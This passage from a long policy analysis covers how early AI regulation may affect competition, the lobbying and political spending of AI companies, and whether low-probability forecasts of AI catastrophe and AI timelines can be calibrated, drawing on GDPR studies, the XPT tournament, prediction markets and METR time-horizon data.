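Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, measured market shares directly. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and a visitor's browser contacts each vendor when it loads a page. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be French, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to about 12.5. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so it is hard to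 attribute to anything but the law.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. The index for all vendors rose by 17% in that first week, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25%, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's in 99% of cases. Google and Facebook account for the entire increase in concentration. Among the other vendors, it fell by 6%.

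Small vendors had lost customers within a week, but compliance costs had not driven them out of business. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may see large vendors as offering a better product or less legal risk.

By the end of 2018, 27 weeks after the deadline, overall concentration was back to its old level, though advertising was still 6% more concentrated than before. The recovery is harder to interpret than the initial jump, because the market was growing anyway and the study had no clean control group. Regulators also didn't fine anyone in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have gone back to small vendors because they had learned the law wasn't being enforced. Strict enforcement might have made the entrenchment last longer.

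### From privacy law to frontier AI

We can't infer much from the size of these effects about rules for a few frontier developers. GDPR applied even to people who built apps in their spare time, while the heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. GDPR also reduced what companies could earn by restricting targeted advertising, whereas a duty to publish safety tests costs money but doesn't forbid any source of revenue. In the German survey, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue.

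Still, the worst estimate, taken at face value, gives a rough upper limit on the loss. Suppose Americans gain $200 billion a year from AI beyond what they pay for it, and a disclosure rule destroys 32% of that for ten years. The loss would be $640 billion, or about $1,940 per person. With p at 20% and q at 5%, the rule would have to remove about 2% of the risk to justify that loss. With p at 2% and q at 0.5%, it could never do so, because removing the whole risk is worth only $1,000 per person. So if frontier rules did as much damage as Janßen and colleagues attribute to GDPR, even the cheapest rule would be justified only at the higher probabilities. A rule that exempts most companies should do far less damage.

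The way websites chose their vendors is more relevant to AI than the number of lost apps. A bank that buys an AI system may prefer a supplier that has published a safety framework and passed official tests, even if the law exempts smaller suppliers from both. An exempt startup saves the cost of complying but may still lose cautious customers, and it would give up that saving if it complied voluntarily to win them.

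Losing one of a few frontier developers would raise the index considerably. The index is 1,667 when six equal companies share a market and 2,000 when five do. That 333-point increase is 13 times the one that followed GDPR, and American regulators scrutinise mergers that add about 100 points.

California passed its frontier law only in 2025 and New York's starts in January 2027, so their long-run effects on competition haven't happened yet. The model in the app study suggests that developers who know a law is coming may abandon new projects before it takes effect, while existing products leave the market only when the duties begin. Counting only the companies that leave after a law starts would therefore miss the harm from abandoned projects.

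### What AI policy experts fear

The direct evidence on capture in AI comes mostly from interviews and news reports. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, with four interviews in Europe and the UK. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

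| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management (withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones) | 9 |
| The status of AI executives and engineers | 7 |
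| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none, which is the opposite of what critics of early regulation fear. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two played it down. One said that AI companies weren't yet trying to use regulation to protect themselves from competitors because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars.

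The first of these reasons is out of date, now that the leading companies take in billions of dollars. A third expert had said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. This motive fits today's market better.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. The sample is small, and the researchers invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. People at startups might have worried more about rules that protect the leading companies.

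A larger study of news coverage supports the same conclusion. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and to evade or reinterpret existing laws. The usual justifications were all arguments for fewer rules: that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. But the study shows what journalists reported, not how often industry succeeded, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

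### Industry influence on the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the best-documented case of AI companies trying to change a major law, and most of the evidence shows them trying to weaken it. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had pushed for a broad exemption for open-source models and for higher computing thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced. One expert said that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

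The most famous lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. His case is a textbook example of the "revolving door" between government and industry, but it is weak evidence of entrenchment because Mistral was challenging the American leaders. The exemption might have weakened the law while strengthening competition.

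The lobbying continued after the law passed. Birhane and colleagues report that the code of practice for general-purpose models, which industry helped to draft, became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. They also criticise the Commission for adopting industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before it was fully in force. The timing suggests capture, but officials could have concluded independently that parts of a complicated law were unworkable. Proving capture would require evidence that they changed their minds because of the companies and that the public is worse off.

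### American money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 US midterms. Campaign finance records show fairly clearly who funded each side. The table draws on *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

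| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

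Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that groups on both sides were also active in state races.

Bores is a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive race, and she lost too.

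Lobbying is harder to classify as support or opposition, because federal disclosures list amounts and topics but not whether a company supported a bill. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, reports that Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company. For the first quarter, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million from 11 technology companies and their trade associations.

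Groups outside industry have far fewer lobbyists than industry does. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. In POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the head of one AI safety group says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is wrong about elections, since Public First, which supports regulation, outspent its opponents in the most expensive race of the primaries.

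### Do incumbents want regulation?

The claim that incumbents want regulation fits Anthropic but not the donors around OpenAI. Both companies are far above the revenue thresholds in the state laws, so both should gain if those laws hold back smaller rivals. Yet a network that OpenAI's president helped to fund spent over $8 million to defeat a candidate who helped write one of those laws, the RAISE Act. That spending is hard to explain if the law obviously benefits the leading companies.

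The evidence has limits. Brockman gave his own money, and Andreessen and Horowitz invest in startups as well as in leading companies. Leading the Future also wants a national rulebook, so it doesn't oppose all regulation. A company could oppose a patchwork of state laws and still welcome a federal law that suits it.

A company's opposition to a rule doesn't prove that the rule is good for competition, either. Suppose a law costs an incumbent $50 million a year and brings it $20 million in business from weakened rivals. The incumbent will lobby against the law because it loses money overall, even though the law entrenches it. The app developers who complained about GDPR were right about their costs, and Google's managers, if they complained, were probably right about theirs too.

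The rival claim, that industry captures policy by preventing rules, fits more of the evidence. Most of the interviewed experts feared this kind of capture, and most of the lobbying over the EU AI Act matches it. But the companies have had limited success. California, New York and the EU all passed laws, and Leading the Future's spending failed in its biggest general election race.

Calling the absence of a law "capture" also assumes that the public would be better off with the law. If p × q × r × L is smaller than C, companies that block a rule are serving the public, whatever their motives. The charge of capture therefore can't be used to show that early regulation is worthwhile. Critics who describe Anthropic's proposals as capture likewise assume that the public would be better off without them.

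### Does waiting make capture less likely?

Critics of early rules argue that legislators who regulate in a hurry have to rely on the dominant companies for advice, and that waiting gives universities and government agencies time to build up knowledge (e.g. *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

Officials already have access to a good deal of outside expertise, though. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI to find out whether companies dominate the evidence that officials receive. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

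An agency can cite a comment without being influenced by it. Tran and colleagues mention a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also note that companies can reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. And academics are not always independent. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. Waiting for more research won't fix this if the companies continue to fund that research.

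Supporters of early rules answer that regulators who wait will face richer opponents. POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. About half of the roughly $37 million they have spent since the start of 2024 came in 2026.

But the leading companies can already afford almost any lobbying campaign. With annualised revenue of $65 billion, Anthropic takes in $79 million, the total congressional spending of all the AI super PACs, in about 11 hours. Further growth matters mainly because a company with ten times the revenue has ten times as much to lose from a strict law, so it has reason to spend more to stop one.

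Waiting to regulate could also lead more industries to lobby for rules that protect them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, health companies, media companies and many others. As AI takes over more of their work, they may try to use a regulator to protect themselves. Rules written in 2030 might then be too strict about AI that gives cheap legal advice, and no better at preventing a catastrophe than rules written today.

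Early rules carry a risk because staff at a regulatory agency can move on to better-paid jobs. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Another worried more about delay, because each year that officials fail to apply existing laws to technology companies makes that failure seem more normal. Each view is one expert's informed guess.

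It is also unclear how hard early rules are to undo. New York amended the RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it, and the EU postponed parts of the AI Act before they applied. Both changes made the laws easier on companies, which suggests legislators can quickly loosen rules that powerful companies dislike. The worry about permanence is most serious for rules that incumbents support, which could last much longer because the startups that would have fought them may never be founded.

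Public attention may matter as much as the companies' wealth. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Money probably buys less influence while voters are this interested. That favours passing laws now if the interest is likely to fade, though legislators will lose less by waiting if anger about AI keeps growing. But few voters ever follow the technical details of a regulation, where companies have the greatest advantage.

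None of these studies compares similar industries that were regulated at different times, which is what we would need to tell whether early or late rules are more prone to capture. Europe and the United States may eventually provide such a comparison, since the EU already has rules for general-purpose models and Congress has passed no comparable law. It would be an imperfect test, because the same few companies sell in both markets and may follow the stricter rules everywhere. For now, arguments that either early or late rules invite capture rest mostly on theory.

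## Can anyone tell whether a low-probability forecast is well calibrated?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain, and a year or two of forecasts is enough to check this. Nobody can check in this way whether early transformative AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone. But the case for costly rules depends on such numbers. In the cost-benefit example, licensing was easy to justify at the higher values of p and q but not at the lower ones. If forecasters can't tell whether the higher or lower values are right, regulators can't use expected value to decide whether to license AI developers.

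### The case against extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, to a theory or to their own judgement, and that none of these works for extinction by AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Someone has to decide which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that no country had left the euro by 2015, but that forecasters could still group a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For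 AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good enough theory can replace past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Theories of AI are much less firm. Some forecasts assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is a guess that relies on another guess about the brain, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

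That leaves judgement, and judgements differ enormously. Participants in the 2022 XPT gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the experts gave estimates at least 100 times as high as those of a quarter of the superforecasters. The participants had months to argue and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

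Narayanan and Kapoor direct these objections at forecasts of extinction. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because these are settled often enough for forecasters to build a track record. But they object that people define the milestones badly. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance to human–machine parity before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they believed this about parity in the ordinary sense, they would want governments to make the safe arrival of AGI a global priority. They don't, because the question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and passing exams is weak evidence that AI can do people's jobs.

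So the objection is much stronger against estimates of q, the chance of catastrophe, than against estimates of p, the chance of early arrival. Better definitions could resolve most of the criticisms of forecasts of p.

### How scoring rules treat rare events

A forecaster without data or a theory might still appeal to their track record. Tournaments use scoring rules to measure track records. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better under both rules.

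| Forecast | Log penalty if it doesn't happen | Log penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't happen | Brier penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million. That estimate is 10,000 times too high, but on average it adds only 0.01 to their logarithmic penalty, about the same as giving a fair coin a 57% chance of landing heads. Under the Brier score it adds only 0.0001, as much as giving the coin 51%. A forecaster can therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still outscore others by being slightly better at forecasting elections and interest rates. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think that even an excellent forecasting record gives no support to someone's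 1% estimate of the chance of extinction.

Forecasters receive a far larger penalty for underestimates than for overestimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster will report the high end of their range, which would inflate the estimates. The distortion is smaller than it sounds, because under both rules a forecaster who is evenly split between 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average of about 0.5%, which is also the figure to act on.

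### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

To show how weak the penalty is, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always gives the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each must answer about a hundred million questions before F has a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias from a track record.

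The figures are huge because the difference in skill is tiny compared with the effect of luck. F and G differ only on questions with a true probability below 1%, which make up one question in 100. On those questions, F's expected advantage is about 0.0025 under the logarithmic score, so it averages 0.000025 over all questions. Luck moves the score on a single question by several tenths.

Much of that luck arises because the set-up, oddly, gives F and G different questions, so one may get an easier set. If both answer the same questions, they score the same on 99 out of 100, so luck on those doesn't affect the comparison. An examiner who suspects G of exaggerating rare dangers can also limit the questions to those.

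The following calculation is new, not Narayanan and Kapoor's. Suppose F and G answer the same questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. F gains an average of 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. F then has a 95% chance of being ahead after roughly 1,100 to 1,400 questions, depending on how we adjust for the lopsided effect of the few events that do happen. For the Brier score, about a thousand questions are enough, rather than a trillion. The XPT had only 172 questions, but a tournament with a thousand is far from impossible.

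An even easier test is to count how many of the forecast events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster rates 300 unrelated events at 1%, about three of them should happen. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so if none happens, the forecaster has probably been exaggerating the probabilities. The same test needs 3,000 events for a rating of 0.1% and three million for a rating of one in a million. A sceptic's claim that an AI catastrophe is a one-in-a-million event is therefore harder to confirm than a 1% forecast, although a single catastrophe would discredit it.

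Skilled forecasters seem to make useful distinctions between small probabilities. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which has an interest in predicting mass atrocities, reports research showing that forecasts became less accurate when analysts' probabilities were rounded off. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who worked on the research, said that forecasters gained the most from precision when they described very small probabilities.

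But all these tests need many unrelated events. If one financial crisis would bring down most of 300 banks, 300 forecasts about whether they will fail in the same year test a forecaster little better than one forecast would. The events must also resemble the one that matters. A forecaster who passes the test on coups, dam failures and government defaults might not be skilled at forecasting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would compare this person to a brilliant election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should expect skill at forecasting elections to carry over to aliens.

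No one can build a track record of forecasting extinction, because any record people could check would show that humanity survived, however good or bad the forecasts were. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's sample-size argument much weaker than it looks, but they don't need it. The lack of comparable events is enough to prevent anyone from verifying an estimate of q.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million?

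The public's estimates of extinction risk vary greatly with how the question is asked, which suggests that people don't hold firm beliefs about it. The XPT's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, they gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked respondents to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier AI estimate.

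The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. People who answer in percentages may rarely think of going below 1%. But some of the examples were very unlikely, such as a newborn's 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president, and they may have pulled the answers down. So the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, and most people probably had no number in mind until they were asked for one.

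Asking for percentages doesn't produce stable answers either. Rethink Priorities (2024) mentions its earlier survey, in which the US public's median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI this century was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Asking about a risk can itself raise people's estimates. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about plans for further research, explains that people tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until somebody asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight.

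Experts on AI risk have usually thought about extinction before, and superforecasters are used to small numbers, so a change of format would probably affect them less. But even a much smaller effect would matter. Lowering the AI experts' median by a factor of 100, instead of 600,000, would take it from 3% to 0.03%. Until somebody runs the experiment on experts, a government can't rule out a drop that large.

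### Long shots in prediction markets

Prediction markets come closer than surveys to a large test of low probabilities, because traders lose money when they are wrong. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 5 cents implies roughly a 5% chance. If buyers of cheap contracts lose money on average, the market has overestimated unlikely events. Researchers call this the favourite–longshot bias and have known about it from horse betting for decades.

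*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines over 300,000 prices on the American market Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, so the prices were about two and a half times what the contracts paid out on average. At such low prices, an error of a few percentage points can cause a large proportional loss. For example, a 5-cent contract that pays out 3% of the time loses its buyers 40% of their money on average. The paper reproduces the pattern with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. It also finds some signs that the bias was shrinking by 2025.

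The results from Polymarket, another large market, are less tidy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades up to March 2026. Whether buyers of long shots lost money depended on how the researchers took the average:

| Method of averaging | Return on contracts under 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% |
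| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% |

An event here can include many contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election, and these are not separate tests because only one candidate can win. The dollar-weighted estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. So even with hundreds of millions of trades, it is hard to say whether people overestimate unlikely events in general. The answer is clearer for politics, where long shots lost 16% when every contract counted equally and 46% when every dollar did. In sports, there was no clear loss.

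AI risk is a bad subject for such a market because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out, and other bets would take a long time to pay. If a contract on a disaster within ten years costs 2 cents, anyone betting against it must put up 98 cents for a decade to gain 2 cents, and a savings account would pay more. Few people will make that bet, so the price can stay too high even if everybody knows it. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier research that found this kind of distortion in contracts traded long before they closed.

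The bias also affects larger probabilities. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every contract equal weight, the largest losses were on contracts that cost around 20 to 25 cents, so a one-in-five chance of early arrival could be an overestimate too. Still, the errors are modest compared with the disagreement about extinction. The largest of these corrections, dividing by two and a half, lowers a q of 5% to 2%.

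### What came true from the 2022 tournament

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
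| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their logarithmic penalty on the Olympiad question was 3.8, compared with 2.5 for the experts. A 2.3% forecast isn't necessarily wrong when the event happens, since about one in 43 such events should. But all four surprises were in the same direction. They aren't independent tests, however, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused them all.

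Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters' caution made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate here. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

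Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Still, the results suggest that an expert's intuition about the near future adds less than one might hope.

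The most important result for q is that accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship to beliefs about long-run risk, with all the correlations close to zero. Neither people who are worried about AI nor sceptics can claim that the best forecasters agree with them. With only 38 questions, the XPT could have missed a weak relationship, but for now the forecasters' track records give no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%.

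The tournament also tried reciprocal scoring as a substitute for waiting until 2100. Forecasters earn rewards for predicting one another's forecasts, on the theory that the best way to do this is to work out the truth. The participants who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. This favours the sceptics only if careful people tend to converge on the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they do so about AI, because extra effort would uncover little evidence. They also expect later forecasters to copy the XPT's published medians, which would make agreement a misleading sign of knowledge.

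### The record on AI timelines

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and several recent ones can now be compared with what happened. Many of them use a measure called the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for various tasks, most of them in software. An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% (or 50%) of the time.

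In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that the panel expected by December had already happened.

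*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that is the 50% horizon, which METR usually reports first, it isn't directly comparable with the panel's forecast of the 80% horizon. But for GPT-5, in 2025, the 50% horizon was about five and a half times the 80% horizon. At the same ratio, a 40-hour week would correspond to an 80% horizon of about seven hours, twice what the panel expected. The median expert had given only an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030.

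Another forecast fell behind even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers who study how well models reason without writing down intermediate steps predicted a 50% horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, their later test, put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, already around the prediction for 2030.

These misses are weaker evidence if the measure is unreliable, and in part it is. METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,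 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A forecaster can underestimate AI time horizons and still be right that AI will not transform civilisation soon, because models can complete longer tasks without being transformative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

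People who predict early arrival have also been wrong. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The scenario *AI 2027* did much better, but it also predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. It predicted a score of 85% on a leading coding benchmark by the summer, but commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the best score was about 75%. They added that one of its curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Even the 3 hours and 6 minutes reached in May 2026 was less than the four hours predicted.

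Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on the things they could measure, and later raised this to about 75%. They deserve credit for publishing predictions precise enough to be proven wrong. Both helped write the scenario they graded, but their estimates are unfavorable to it.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, revises its forecasts often. A calibrated forecaster will do this, but should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who could would make it immediately. The project has revised in both directions, moving its dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a company would sooner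 lose all its human programmers than stop using it, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He changed it partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than before and partly because a new model had impressed him.

The size of the revisions is more worrying than their direction. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought one was likely to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed the work (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If one uncertain estimate can move a forecast this far in three months, readers should not put much weight on the forecast's exact dates.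 This forecast will be easy to check, though, because 2027 is close.

### Which way do the errors point?

Broad panels and superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, while the boldest forecasters have expected too much too soon. The LEAP panel, which gave AGI by 2039 a chance of roughly 20%, is the kind of group whose forecasts have been too low, so the true chance may well be higher. But the panel underestimated performance on tests, and its definition of AGI also requires AI to beat skilled professionals in every office job. The Forecasting Research Institute will get a better test in 2030, when more XPT questions come due. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

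There are reasons to suspect that estimates of q are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and that people worried about extinction may be drawn to forecasting it. The XPT sample gives this some support. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader quotes the institute's finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. Another notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which may have left the experts who took the subject most seriously.

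Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictive policies. The XPT results suggest one important reason. A forecast of extinction by 2100 depends partly on how likely dangerous AI is to be built, so forecasters who underestimate AI progress will also underestimate the risk, even if they are right about how dangerous such AI would be. Suppose a superforecaster put the chance of building it at 20% and the risk of extinction if it were built at 2%. The combined forecast would be 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' actual median. If the chance of building it is really 80%, the same 2% gives a combined risk of 1.6%.

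So the record gives some reason to raise cautious estimates of p and lower the boldest ones, but it gives no reliable correction for q. Events will settle p sooner than q. If one forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and another gives it 2%, its arrival would favour the first forecaster by a factor of ten. Five years without it would favour the second by a factor of only about 1.2, which would hardly refute the first. Even an early arrival might not help much with q. If AI arrived and no catastrophe followed, the evidence would favour an estimate of 0.5% for q over one of 5% by a factor of less than 1.05.

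## What should governments do with forecasts they cannot fully trust?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI without a track record that could show whether q is 5% or 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to explain to the public where it came from, and she can't do that unless the forecaster can. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions and think no estimate of extinction risk meets it.

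### Who has to prove what?

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that their principle would invalidate a large share of existing law and prevent most new regulation. Tokson adds that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when experts could only estimate or guess at the risks.

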